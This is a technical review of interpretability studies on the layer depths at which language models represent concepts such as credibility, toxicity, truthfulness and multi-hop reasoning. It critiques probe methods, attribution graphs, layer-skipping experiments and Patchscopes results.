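On average, a concept has 2.20 regions per model in version 2, down from 3.4 in version 1, which used an earlier set of texts. The number depends partly on the threshold for counting a peak. In GPT-2-XL, lowering the threshold from 10 to 0.5 per cent of the maximum raises the total for the seven concepts from seven regions to ten. Still, many of the curves clearly have more than one peak, which is a problem for any study that reports one depth per concept.

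The most striking case is credibility, whose separation in GPT-2-XL was highest at layer 29 of 48 (a relative depth of 60 per cent) in version 1 and at layer 45 (94 per cent) in version 2. The model was the same, but Henry had rebuilt the collection of texts so that it actually contained 250 pairs per concept, and a different peak became the highest.

A peak layer can jump like this when two peaks have similar heights. Suppose a curve has one peak of 1.00 at layer 12 and another of 1.02 at layer 45. Lowering the second by 3 per cent moves the peak layer from 94 to 25 per cent of the model's depth, even though the curve looks almost the same. If a curve has only one peak, small changes in the data usually move it by a few layers at most.

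The depth of credibility also varies between models. Henry places it in the first quarter of the network in 9 of 28 models. That count and the 94 per cent figure come from different methods, which may explain some of the contrast. But an average depth is not useful for a concept that appears in the first quarter of some models and the last layers of another. If credibility peaked at 20 per cent depth in nine models and at 75 per cent in the other 19, the mean would be 57 per cent, where it peaks in none of them.

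When a concept has both an early and a later peak in decodability, the peaks may reflect two different properties with the same label, each with its own depth. The early peak may come from lexical cues, as Henry finds that regions in the first layers are concentrated in concepts with strong cues, such as negation and credibility. The later peak might reflect something that needs more context, such as a confident claim from a source with no expertise. Defining a concept's depth as the earliest layer at which it is decodable would ignore this later peak, and credibility would often count as a shallow concept.

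Henry predicted this division, with words producing the shallow peaks and context the deep ones, but a test didn't support it. The test compared the separating direction at each peak with the embeddings of relevant words, such as "reliable" and "dubious". If words produced the shallow peak, its direction should have resembled those embeddings more than the deep peak's direction did. The cosine similarity was about 0.02 at both peaks. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because hidden states can carry a word's meaning without resembling its embedding, as in the tests on split words. Replacing the cue words in the texts and checking which peak shrinks would be a better test.

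### Changing directions

Linear probes trained at two different layers can be equally accurate while relying on completely different directions. To check for this, Henry took the concepts with more than one peak and compared the direction between the class means at a shallow peak with the direction at a deep one. The comparison covered 34 combinations of concept and model, with six concepts in total. The average cosine similarity for each concept was between 0.12 and 0.41, or angles of about 83 to 66 degrees. A probe trained at the shallow peak would therefore capture only a small part of the difference between the classes at the deep one.

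A single direction that turns gradually from layer to layer would give the same low cosines as two separate representations of credibility, so the cosines alone don't show that the model has two. Version 1 came close to this conclusion when it described the change between peaks as an abrupt "phase transition". Version 2 withdraws that description because a later check found that the direction doesn't change especially fast at the boundaries between regions.

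The direction also changes a lot within a single region, which is another reason for caution. Henry compared the direction at the start of the main region with the direction at its end for 17 concepts in each of 29 models, or 493 combinations. The mean cosine was 0.285, an angle of about 73 degrees. Estimation error alone would have left the cosine near 0.97, so the direction does change, but about as much within one region as between two peaks. The low cosine partly reflects the number of layers between the two ends of a region, which can extend over most of the network.

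Both results make it harder to interpret peak separation as the place where a concept "forms", but they don't rule out a single depth for a concept. A concept could become decodable at one layer and remain so while later blocks move the information into new directions. In the same 493 combinations, a direction from the layer just after a region performed better than one from the peak 341 times. Henry's control shows that this advantage comes from using later layers in general. The layer after the region performed better than other layers at a similar depth only 263 times, or 53 per cent, which is indistinguishable from chance.

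Interventions haven't shown that peaks matter more than other layers for the model's output either. Henry removed the concept's direction at a given layer and measured how much this reduced the separation between the two classes in the final layer. Removing it at a peak usually had a larger effect than removing it at a layer far from one. Henry acknowledges that this test is partly circular, because it selects layers with high separation, deletes the direction that produces it and then measures separation again. A small pilot measured next-token predictions instead. Removing the direction affected the predictions in nearly all the models, but removing it at a peak suppressed the concept no more reliably than removing it at a matched control layer.

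### Region width and abstraction

Henry also predicted that more abstract concepts would have wider regions, reasoning that a model needs more layers to build them. This differs from the concept-depth hypothesis, since a concept can form over many layers and still start early. The correlation between a region's width and the concept's abstraction is 0.307 in version 2 and 0.294 in version 1. Affective and epistemic concepts tend to have wider regions than relational and syntactic ones.

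With a correlation of 0.307, abstraction accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in width. Henry ranked the concepts by abstraction before looking at the widths, so the widths could not have influenced the ranking. But the ranking is still one person's judgement, although the original plan was to use an external scale, such as people's ratings of how concrete a word is. The analysis in version 1 also covered only six concepts, because Henry left out credibility for its two peaks and high variance. Measuring each concept in many models makes the widths more precise but still leaves only six levels of abstraction to compare, so a single unusual concept could produce the correlation. Henry treats the correlation as a hypothesis for later work.

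The definition of a region creates a further difficulty. The regions cover the whole network without gaps, so their average width in a given model is the number of layers divided by the number of regions. In a 40-layer model, a concept with one peak has a region 40 layers wide, and a concept with two peaks has regions that average 20. "Wider" may therefore just mean "fewer peaks", which would leave open whether abstract concepts take longer to form. Abstract concepts could have fewer peaks for a different reason, such as having fewer lexical cues and so lacking an early peak. Counting only the layers over which separation rises would be closer to the original idea.

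Henry has published the hidden states for all 17 concepts, so other researchers could repeat the analysis with independent ratings of abstraction without running the models again. They could also calculate an onset layer from real probes and check whether it gives a more stable order than the peaks do. None of the 35 models in the main study has 70 billion parameters or more, so finding the order in models of that size would require new measurements.

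## Four concepts traced to the features that make them decodable

Henry's curves show where a model keeps two classes of text far apart, but not which parts of the model separate them. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traces the scores of linear probes back to small components of two models, Gemma-2-2B (26 layers) and Llama-3.2-1B (16 layers). It covers four concepts, with 5,000 texts in each class.

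| Concept | Positive texts | Negative texts |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Toxic sentences | Non-toxic rewrites of the same sentences |
| Sentiment | Positive film reviews | Negative film reviews |
| Reasoning | Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | Questions about a single fact (TriviaQA) |
| Truthfulness | True statements | False statements |

### Belief points in two models

Each probe reads the last token's hidden state $h$ and takes its direction from the difference between the two class means at that layer:

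$$\theta = \frac{\mu^{+} - \mu^{-}}{\lVert \mu^{+} - \mu^{-} \rVert}, \qquad S = \theta^{\top} h .$$

The belief point is the layer at which the average score of the positive texts, $\bar{S}^{+}$, rises most from the layer before:

$$L_b = \arg\max_{l}\left(\bar{S}^{+}_{l} - \bar{S}^{+}_{l-1}\right).$$

The belief point applies the steepest-rise measure to the probe's raw score instead of its accuracy. Palit and colleagues prefer it to peak accuracy because a probe can do well at a layer that only retains what much earlier layers computed. They also require the probe's accuracy at the belief point to be close to its peak.

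| Concept | Gemma: layer | Relative depth | Accuracy | Llama: layer | Relative depth | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 14 | 54% | 88.2% | 1 | 6% | 55.2% |
| Reasoning | 15 | 58% | 87.6% | 9 | 56% | 76.5% |
| Sentiment | 21 | 81% | 80.1% | 15 | 94% | 63.0% |
| Toxicity | 22 | 85% | 90.0% | 14 | 88% | 90.9% |

Reasoning and toxicity have nearly the same relative depth in both models. Truthfulness moves from the middle of Gemma to the first layer of Llama, where the probe is right only 55.2 per cent of the time. Accuracy hardly changes across Llama's layers, so even the first layer meets the requirement that accuracy be close to its peak. The early depth therefore doesn't mean that Llama distinguishes true statements from false ones almost immediately.

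Five of the six pairs of concepts come in the same order in both models, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.67. With only four concepts, a random order would match at least this closely one time in six. Three of the five matches also depend on truthfulness coming first in Llama.

Palit and colleagues describe sentiment as an early-layer signal when they introduce their datasets, but its belief points are at 81 and 94 per cent of the depth, and they later group it with toxicity as a concept that consolidates late. By contrast, Jin and colleagues' probes on the older Gemma-2B gained most of their accuracy on film reviews in the first quarter of the layers.

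Toxicity's depth depends even more clearly on the choice of measure. Probes can decode it from early layers in both models, so it would count as shallow by onset layer, but it is the deepest concept in Gemma by belief point. Reasoning also comes before sentiment by belief point in both models, which contradicts the ranking of factual, emotional and inferential tasks in *Exploring Concept Depth*.

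### From a probe score back to features

To explain a probe score, one has to know what each block contributed to it. Single neurons in a feed-forward network are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. Palit and colleagues therefore replace each feed-forward network with a transcoder, a separately trained network that approximates its output as a sum of features:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b .$$

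Here $f_i$ is how active feature $i$ is, $d_i$ is the vector it adds to the hidden state, and $b$ is a constant. Only a few features are active on any one token, so it is practical to look up the texts that activate each of them. The version used here is a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature can also add vectors at later layers. A signal that persists through the network therefore doesn't need a separate feature at every layer.

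The tracing works on one prompt at a time. The method runs the prompt and then fixes the attention patterns and other non-linear steps at the values they had in that run. Everything that remains is linear, so the probe score splits into contributions from the active features. In simplified form,

$$\text{contribution}_i = f_i \;\theta^{\top} J_i\, d_i ,$$

where the matrix $J_i$ describes how the vector $d_i$ changes on its way to the probe's layer. If a feature has an activation of 4 and each unit raises the score by 1.5, it contributes 6. The same calculation shows how earlier features contribute to later ones. Keeping only the features that account for 80 per cent of the total effect leaves a graph of a few hundred features.

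Earlier work traced such graphs back from the score of the next token. Palit and colleagues instead trace them back from the probe score, a method they call Concept-Targeted Attribution. In one of their examples, a harassment report quotes an insult, and the model might then predict the harmless word "removed". A graph traced back from that word's score would show why the model chose it, but not how the model represented the insult.

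In Gemma, much of the toxicity score can be traced to two features in the first block, each active in about half of the prompts. One responds to insults about people's intelligence and the other to expletives and slurs. The set of features present in a prompt predicts the probe's score fairly well at every layer, with a rank correlation of at least 0.66. The jump at layer 22 therefore looks more like Gemma amplifying an early signal than detecting toxicity for the first time.

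Palit and colleagues chose paired sentences so that the probe couldn't rely on topical keywords. But the rewrites keep the topic and remove the offensive words, so the probe can still use the strongest lexical cue, which is whether those words are present.

The feature descriptions may also be inaccurate. The supposed slur feature also appears in 87 of 100 film-review prompts and is about equally active on positive and negative reviews, so it must respond to something broader than slurs.

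The graphs also stop changing much long before most of the belief points. The overlap between neighbouring layers' graphs reaches about 0.9 somewhere between layers 8 and 12 and stays there, at least for the one prompt per concept that Palit and colleagues show. Two graphs of 100 features each have this overlap if they share 95 features (out of 105 in total). If the same features contribute to the probe's input from layer 12 onwards, a belief point at layer 21 or 22 is weak evidence of when the model assembled them.

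The shape of the graphs also predicts probe accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.91 in Gemma. Each test layer was new to the predictor, but the training data could include neighbouring layers, which have very similar graphs and accuracies. In Llama, predictions for a concept left out of training were poor, with correlations from −0.74 to 0.48.

### Removing features

Palit and colleagues then tested whether the features behind a probe score also affect what the model writes. For each prompt, they built one graph for the probe score and another for the next token, both at the belief point. They then removed the features found only in the probe's graph, only in the token's graph, or in both. These are the results for Gemma, with the share of prompts in which the most likely next token changed.

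| Concept | Original score | Probe-only removed: score | Token changed | Output-only removed: score | Token changed | Shared removed: score | Token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 | 0% | 101.8 | 100% | 36.5 | 38% |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 | 0% | 28.7 | 100% | 0.6 | 30% |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 | 0% | −20.9 | 92% | −11.2 | 17% |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 | 25% | 41.8 | 100% | 2.9 | 67% |

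Removing about 190 probe-only features cuts the toxicity score by 60 per cent without changing the next token in any prompt. Removing about 350 output-only features changes the next token in every prompt but lowers the score by less than one point. Much of what makes toxicity decodable at layer 22 is therefore unnecessary for choosing the next token. This is a good reason not to treat the belief point as the depth at which Gemma uses the concept.

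Gemma may still use information about toxicity in some way. None of the prompts includes a question about whether the text is toxic, so the best next word may not depend on toxicity. A feature could also affect a word several tokens later, or change the probabilities without changing the most likely word.

The split into groups also makes the result partly predictable. A feature counts as probe-only because the tracing found that it contributes little to the next token, so removing it should not change that token. Removing it still tests this, because the tracing relies on an approximation that could have been wrong, and for truthfulness the token did change in 25 per cent of prompts.

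About half of the features in the probe graphs are shared with the output graphs, although Palit and colleagues conclude that representing a concept and producing output rely on non-overlapping circuits. For toxicity, there are about 166 shared features, and removing them lowers the score slightly more than removing the probe-only features does. For truthfulness, removing the shared features lowers the score by 93 per cent and changes the output token in two thirds of the prompts. In Llama, however, removing the shared toxicity features raises the score from 0.43 to 0.67.

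There are no comparisons with random features, and the output-only groups are mostly larger than the probe-only ones. Tiwari and colleagues controlled for both in their experiment on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, where the output directly depended on the concept. The model had to label statements true or false and was told to answer incorrectly. They ranked features by how well each aligned with a truth probe at layer 20 and by how sensitive the answer was to each.

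| Features removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 13–27% |
| High only in the probe's ranking | 6% |
| Random | 1% |
| The probe's whole direction | 18% |

The first three rows compare sets of equal size, and the model gave valid answers throughout. Gemma evidently uses some of the truth information that the probe finds at this layer. In one breakdown, 86 answers changed from "true" to "false" and 4 changed the other way, so removing the features made the model less likely to answer "true" without making it more honest.

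A decodable concept can look unused when the task doesn't require it. One could measure the depth at which a model uses toxicity by asking it to classify texts by toxicity and repeating the feature removal at every layer. Palit and colleagues removed features only at the belief point, so their results can't show whether toxicity matters more at another layer.

### Reasoning labels from two datasets

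All the positive examples for reasoning come from HotpotQA and all the negative ones from TriviaQA. A probe can therefore separate the classes using other differences between the datasets, without detecting reasoning. The contrast follows *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025), which also compares average hidden states on reasoning and recall questions. Palit and colleagues argue that using general-knowledge questions in both classes controls for format, and they limit the texts to 60 tokens, but neither step equalises wording or average length.

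Their own tracing suggests that wording matters. One feature appears in the graphs of 71 reasoning prompts and no recall prompts, and it responds to phrases like "formal or casual" and "fiction from nonfiction". The cue isn't arbitrary, since comparing two things often requires two facts, but a model can recognise a comparison from the word "or" without looking up either fact.

A classifier based on word counts can do very well on this kind of contrast. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared 200 mathematics problems with 200 factual questions, some of them from TriviaQA. With the two sets matched for length, such a classifier reached 96 per cent, against 99.75 per cent for the best probe on Qwen3-0.6B. Mathematics problems differ more from trivia in vocabulary than HotpotQA questions do, so word counts would probably do worse on the questions Palit and colleagues used. Without that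 baseline, though, it is unclear how much of their 87.6 per cent in Gemma comes from wording.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, examined the same problem in Qwen3-14B. They took deductive, inductive and abductive questions (abduction means inferring the best explanation) from three datasets. A probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the type of reasoning perfectly. They then used linear regression to remove everything in the hidden states that could be predicted from the dataset, the number of answer options and the response length. Accuracy fell to 33.5 per cent, practically chance.

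Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the separation comes entirely from format, but their experiment can't distinguish the effect of format from that of reasoning type. Each type of reasoning came from exactly one dataset, so removing all linear information about the dataset also removes all linear information about the type. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model represented deduction perfectly.

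Their accuracy curve starts near chance and climbs to 100 per cent at 80 per cent of the depth, as the concept-depth hypothesis would predict for a difficult concept. But the labels are equivalent to the names of three datasets, so a probe could reach this accuracy by telling the datasets apart. A late rise in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a probe has found reasoning.

Taking both classes from the same source would be a better design. For a question about another film by the director of *Spirited Away*, the single-fact version could ask who directed *Spirited Away*. The two questions would share their topic and most of their vocabulary, though the experimenter would still have to match their lengths.

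### Raw scores and longer hidden states

The toxicity score at the belief point is 102.5 in Gemma and 0.43 in Llama, although the probes are almost equally accurate (90.0 and 90.9 per cent). A raw score clearly depends on more than how decodable the concept is. Since $\theta$ has length 1, the score is the length of the hidden state times the cosine of its angle with the probe's direction:

$$S = \lVert h \rVert \cos\alpha .$$

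The score of positive texts can therefore rise just because hidden states get longer, as in this invented example.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Length | 50 | 60 | 75 | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| Score | 2.5 | 12 | 22.5 | 30 | 45 | 75 |

The angle stops changing at layer 3, but the score rises most at layer 6, so layer 6 becomes the belief point. If the hidden states only got longer after layer 3, a probe would be just as accurate at layer 3 as at layer 6. Palit and colleagues plot scores relative to layer 0, but subtracting a constant doesn't correct for the effect of length.

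The bias favours late belief points, and the ones for toxicity and sentiment are in the last fifth of both models. The bias may be modest in Gemma-2-2B, since hidden states grew only 1.5-fold over the layers that *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) analysed. Growth of that size can't produce a large rise by itself, but it could determine which of several similar steps is the steepest.

The belief point also doesn't depend on the negative texts. If a block adds the same vector to the representation of every text, the scores of both classes move together, and the belief point can fall at that block even though the classes are no easier to separate.

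Reasoning in Gemma may be an example. Its average score drops below zero between layers 6 and 14 and recovers at layer 15, the belief point. Palit and colleagues suggest that combining several facts temporarily pushes the hidden state towards factual recall. They also interpret the score of −21.4 in the removal experiment as the absence of a reasoning signal. But their classifier divides the classes at the midpoint between the two average scores, not at zero, so a negative score can still fall on the reasoning side. A shift in the scores of all questions could explain both the dip and the recovery.

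Dividing the gap between the classes by the spread of scores within them would correct for both problems:

$$D_l = \frac{\bar{S}^{+}_l - \bar{S}^{-}_l}{\sigma_l},$$

where $\sigma_l$ is the standard deviation of the scores within each class. A shift common to both classes cancels in the numerator, and doubling every hidden state doubles the numerator and the denominator alike. Unlike Henry's measure of separation, $D_l$ counts only the spread along the probe's direction, so it is closely tied to the probe's accuracy. The steepest rise in $D_l$ would be a more convincing belief point, and Palit and colleagues could calculate it from the hidden states they already used to train the probes.

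## Multi-step questions and harder mathematics

Researchers can make a question harder by adding steps without changing its type. For example, to complete "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", a model that hasn't memorised the answer as a single fact has to identify John Lennon first and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. Researchers call each step a hop and the intermediate result, here John Lennon, the bridge entity.

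The argument that more hops should need later layers starts from the fact that a transformer has no recurrence within a forward pass, the single run through the layers that produces the next token. Layer 10 can use the results of layers 1 to 9 but never those of layer 11. If the model identifies John Lennon at layer 11, it has to find his spouse at layer 12 or later, even if it normally retrieves facts about spouses at layer 5. For a chain of $k$ dependent steps, where step $i$ finishes at layer $l_i$,

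$$l_1 < l_2 < \dots < l_k .$$

Small models trained on multi-step questions behave as the argument predicts. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on artificial questions with two, three and four hops. The number of layers the models needed grew linearly with the number of hops, and the amount of training data they needed grew exponentially.

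However, the argument only sets a minimum. Four hops need at least four layers, but Llama 3.1 70B has 80. Some chains also take fewer rounds than they have steps. A model could combine eight family relations in pairs, reducing them to four, then two, then one, in three rounds instead of seven. It may also have memorized the answer to a common question. A large model could therefore answer harder questions without using later layers, and whether it does so has to be tested.

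### Skipping layers

Csordás and colleagues looked for this pattern in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3. They ran most of their experiments on Llama 3.1 70B, using only ten random problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They repeated their main experiments on models with 8 to 405 billion parameters.

Layer skipping tests which later layers depend on a given layer. Let $c_l = h_l - h_{l-1}$ be what layer $l$ adds to the hidden state. The researchers run a prompt normally and then again without layer $s$, so that layer $s+1$ receives the output of layer $s-1$. The effect on a later layer $l$ is

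$$E_{s \to l} = \frac{\lVert c_l - \bar{c}_l \rVert}{\lVert c_l \rVert},$$

where $\bar{c}_l$ is what layer $l$ adds in the second run. They keep the largest effect over all tokens and prompts, because a model might need some layers only rarely. In a variant, they skip the layer only up to a certain position in the text and measure the effect only on tokens after it. This tests whether later tokens reuse the layer's results.

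In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the first half of the network considerably changed what later layers computed. Skipping one in the second half had much less effect on later layers and almost none on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. Yet layers in the second half mattered about as much as those in the first for predicting the current token. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mostly refines the current prediction and doesn't compute intermediate results for later use.

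In Qwen 3 32B, by contrast, the early layers hardly built on each other's results from earlier tokens, and the model combined information from different tokens only from about layer 40 of 64. The boundary between the two kinds of processing therefore isn't always in the middle of the network.

### Growth of the residual stream

Each block rescales its input to a standard length, so at the start of training all blocks add vectors of similar size to the hidden state. Because the hidden state gets longer with depth, later blocks change its direction less. Training could compensate with larger weights in later layers, but weight decay, which penalizes large weights, discourages this.

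Suppose the embedding has length 1 and each layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the current state. The state entering layer $l$ then has length $\sqrt{l}$, so the layer's relative contribution is $1/\sqrt{l}$. This is 0.32 at layer 10 and 0.16 at layer 40, and it falls by only about 1 per cent between layers 40 and 41. But in Llama 3.1 70B, relative contributions fell sharply near the middle, especially those of attention, and rose again in the last few layers. Gradual growth of the residual stream can't explain such a sharp drop.

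The direction of the added vectors changed at about the same place. Through much of the first half, they tended to point against the existing hidden state, which Csordás and colleagues interpret as erasing features. From the middle onwards, they pointed in a similar direction to the hidden state, strengthening existing features. The researchers also used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to an intermediate hidden state to get a next-token prediction. These intermediate predictions began to resemble the final one at about the same depth.

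### Depth scores on MATH and MQuAKE

To test the effect of difficulty, Csordás and colleagues summarised the layer-skipping results in a depth score. They averaged each layer's effect on the layers after it, counting only later tokens, to get an importance $e_l$. The depth score is the importance-weighted mean layer:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}.$$

They calculated the score on 20 random examples from each difficulty level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and 20 for each number of hops in MQuAKE, whose questions chain up to four facts. The score didn't rise with difficulty on either dataset, in Llama or Qwen. This was true even of Qwen 3 32B, whose layers divide the computation in an unusual way.

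The result is evidence against a large shift, but the score could miss a small one. If layers 1 to 40 are equally important and the rest don't matter, $d$ is 20.5. If a harder question also depends on layers 41 to 44, $d$ rises only to 22.5. The score also keeps only the largest effect, so one token in an easy problem that happens to depend on late layers can raise the score for its whole level. With 20 examples per level, a shift of one or two layers would be hard to detect.

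Residual erasure shows in more detail how a model handles a single problem. The researchers replace one token's hidden state at one layer with an average hidden state, which contains no information about the problem, and measure how much the answer's probabilities change. A large change means the model still needed that token's information at that layer. If a model solved a sum from left to right across its layers, it should still need the later numbers at layers where it no longer needs the earlier ones.

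In an arithmetic example, Llama 3.1 8B needed all the numbers until about the middle of the network, with no delay for later steps. The result for a two-hop question was less clear, but erasing tokens in the second half of the network again had little effect. The Qwen models used information from the prompt until later layers than Llama did, but also showed no sign of extra depth for later steps. These are individual examples, so they can illustrate the flat depth scores but add little statistical evidence.

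The lack of adaptation may come from training. Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic, and in the few examples they examined, these models used more layers for later steps. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on similar problems seemed to make its late layers more important, but only for the last one or two tokens before the answer.

### A flat depth score and late probe curves

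Jin and colleagues' probes approached their best accuracy at later layers on StrategyQA and Coinflip than on simple factual statements. This is compatible with a flat depth score, because that score measures causal influence within a task, while the probes measure the layer at which labels become readable in different tasks.

A model could use layers 1 to 40 to combine the words of every problem, however hard, and so have the same depth score for each one. A probe might still detect that a statement about a city is true at layer 10, when the model has connected two names, but detect the final state of a coin only at layer 35, when the model has combined four sentences. The real measurements fit this picture reasonably well, since probe accuracy on the reasoning datasets was highest at around half to two thirds of the depth, close to where Llama's layers stop having much effect on later tokens.

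The flat depth score is therefore evidence against the idea that harder problems of the same kind move computation to later layers, but it doesn't contradict the idea that reasoning datasets become decodable later than factual ones.

### Bridge entities in two-hop questions

The serial argument also predicts that the bridge entity comes before the answer within a single question. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, found this order in LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3 and Pythia models. They started with 82,020 two-hop questions and removed those that a model could answer from incomplete versions such as "The spouse of *Imagine* is", because answering these suggests a memorised association.

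They read the hidden states with Patchscopes, which copies a hidden state into a separate prompt that leads the model to describe what that state represents. If the model describes John Lennon, the state contained information about him. The method needs no training, unlike a linear probe, but it doesn't show that the information is linearly decodable.

The table covers questions that the models answered correctly. Biran and colleagues looked for the bridge entity at the last token of the first entity ("Imagine") and for the answer at the last token of the prompt ("is"). They report the first layer at which each became readable, averaged over the questions.

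| Model | Layers | Questions | Bridge entity: found | Mean layer | Answer: found | Mean layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 388 | 56% | 8.9 | 73% | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 554 | 49% | 7.7 | 71% | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 379 | 46% | 8.9 | 74% | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 656 | 63% | 27.1 | 86% | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 173 | 75% | 5.4 | 80% | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 172 | 73% | 5.0 | 77% | 13.5 |

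The bridge entity comes first in all six models, but the gap in LLaMA 3 70B is less than four of its 80 layers. The averages also cover different sets of questions, because the method often found only one of the two entities. The order also depends on the token. At the last token of the prompt, the bridge entity became readable later than the answer in three of the four LLaMA models (for example, at layer 35.2 compared with 30.7 in the 70B model). The two results are compatible, since the model could have used the bridge entity at the earlier token, but they make "the layer of the bridge entity" ambiguous.

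Biran and colleagues also studied questions that a model got wrong even though it could produce both facts separately. They suspected that the model had sometimes identified the bridge entity too late, when the remaining layers no longer held the fact required for the next step. To test this, they copied a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one and ran the model from there, which gave it extra layers of computation. This corrected between 32 and 66 per cent of the failures, depending on the model and token.

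These figures count a question as corrected if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has almost 500 such pairs, so some corrections may be due to luck. Copying in hidden states from unrelated questions, with the same number of attempts, would show how many. The experiment still supports the idea that some of the errors occur because too few layers remain.

### Questions with three and four hops

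Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Layer-Order Inversion* that the order does not hold for longer chains. They applied Patchscopes to MQuAKE questions in GPT-J-6B and Llama 3-8B, keeping only questions where the model answered the full question and each individual step correctly. These are the mean first layers for Llama 3-8B, without filtering of noisy outputs.

| Hops | Questions | First bridge entity, at the subject | Final answer, at the last token |
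|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 609 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 330 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 275 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

On two-hop questions, the bridge entity becomes readable well before the answer, as in the 2024 results, but on four-hop questions the answer becomes readable first. The answer also becomes readable at earlier layers as the number of hops increases, the opposite of what the concept-depth hypothesis predicts. The pattern is less clear in GPT-J, where the answer became readable at layer 9.5 on average across 42 four-hop questions, after the first bridge entity at layer 5.4.

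Liu and colleagues suggest that early layers bring up many related entities at once and that attention in later layers selects the answer from them. Adding noise to early hidden states at the end of the question lowered the probability of the correct answer, particularly in GPT-J and on questions with more hops. So at least in GPT-J, the early information seems to affect the output.

But an answer can be readable early because it is easy to guess. If a long question ends by asking for a continent or an official language, a few common answers are likely whoever the question is about. Keeping only questions for which the model answers every step correctly doesn't remove these cases. Repeating the measurement with the subject's name deleted would show whether the early answer depends on the chain of steps. Until someone does this, the result is better evidence against the idea that steps become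 readable in a strict order than against the idea that the model computes the answer step by step.

### Family stories with two to ten hops

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier tests averaged over too many tokens. If 5 of an answer's 200 tokens need ten extra layers, the average depth rises by only a quarter of a layer. The study used short stories about family relations that end with an unfinished sentence such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", so the whole answer is one token. The stories had two to ten hops, with 100 test stories for each number of hops. The models ranged from GPT-2 to the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4.

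In smaller models, the logit lens usually showed the correct answer beginning to emerge at the same layer for easy and hard stories. In several larger ones, including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-Reasoning, it began to emerge several layers earlier for easy stories. This is the most direct support for the idea that harder questions of the same kind need later layers, although Curth and colleagues call the evidence from pretrained models limited. The harder stories are also longer, so context length could again explain part of the delay. Adding irrelevant sentences to the two-hop stories would control for this.

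In a second experiment, Curth and colleagues traced how information moves between tokens, using up to 30 stories per setting. They changed one relation in a story, for example from "brother" to "father", and then restored the original hidden state at a single token and layer. If restoring the changed word's state brings back the original answer, the model hasn't yet passed the information on by that layer. In longer stories, the information generally left the changed word at earlier layers. On average it also reached the last token earlier, though this didn't hold in a second set of stories with more varied relations.

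The models therefore seem to use more layers for longer chains partly by starting to combine the relations at an earlier layer. Measuring depth only by the layer where the answer appears would miss this, and measuring it by the layer where combining starts could make harder questions look shallower.

The effect was clearer when Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories. When training could change all the weights, accuracy rose at later layers for harder stories, but the models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those in training. When training made only limited changes to the attention weights, the models solved easy and hard stories at similar depths and still handled longer ones. Models can therefore learn to solve harder questions at later layers, but these models didn't need to do so to solve the task.

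### Models that reason in written steps

The serial argument applies to a single forward pass, but a model that writes out its reasoning runs many passes. Once it has written "John Lennon", the name is part of the input, and even the first layers can use it to find the spouse. A model with 64 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can in principle perform about 64,000 dependent layer computations in sequence, so it relies less on the late layers of any one pass to solve a hard problem.

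*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) compares Qwen 2.5 models with versions that DeepSeek trained further on long written reasoning. It uses everyday text completion (HellaSwag), grade-school math problems (GSM8K), and high-school math contest problems (AIME 2024). One measure of depth is the layer where the vectors added to the hidden state stop opposing it and start to strengthen it. Another is the layer where the difference between the logit lens prediction and the final prediction falls below half its maximum.

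| Model | Layers | Change of direction: HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME | Logit lens: HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 27 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 42 |
| DeepSeek version, 14B | 48 | 26 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 39 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 43 | 46 | 46 | 60 | 57 | 59 |
| DeepSeek version, 32B | 64 | 42 | 42 | 46 | 58 | 55 | 57 |

Training on written reasoning didn't increase depth by either measure, which suggests that these models reason better because they write more steps, as Hu and colleagues conclude. They also find that depth is largely independent of difficulty. That seems right for large effects, but the logit-lens depth is two layers greater for AIME than for GSM8K in all four models here, and it isn't lower in any of the twelve models they tested. The other measure doesn't differ consistently between those two datasets. Hu and colleagues describe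 their measures as somewhat unstable, and in one small model the logit-lens depth was 20 on HellaSwag, 1 on GSM8K and 24 on AIME.

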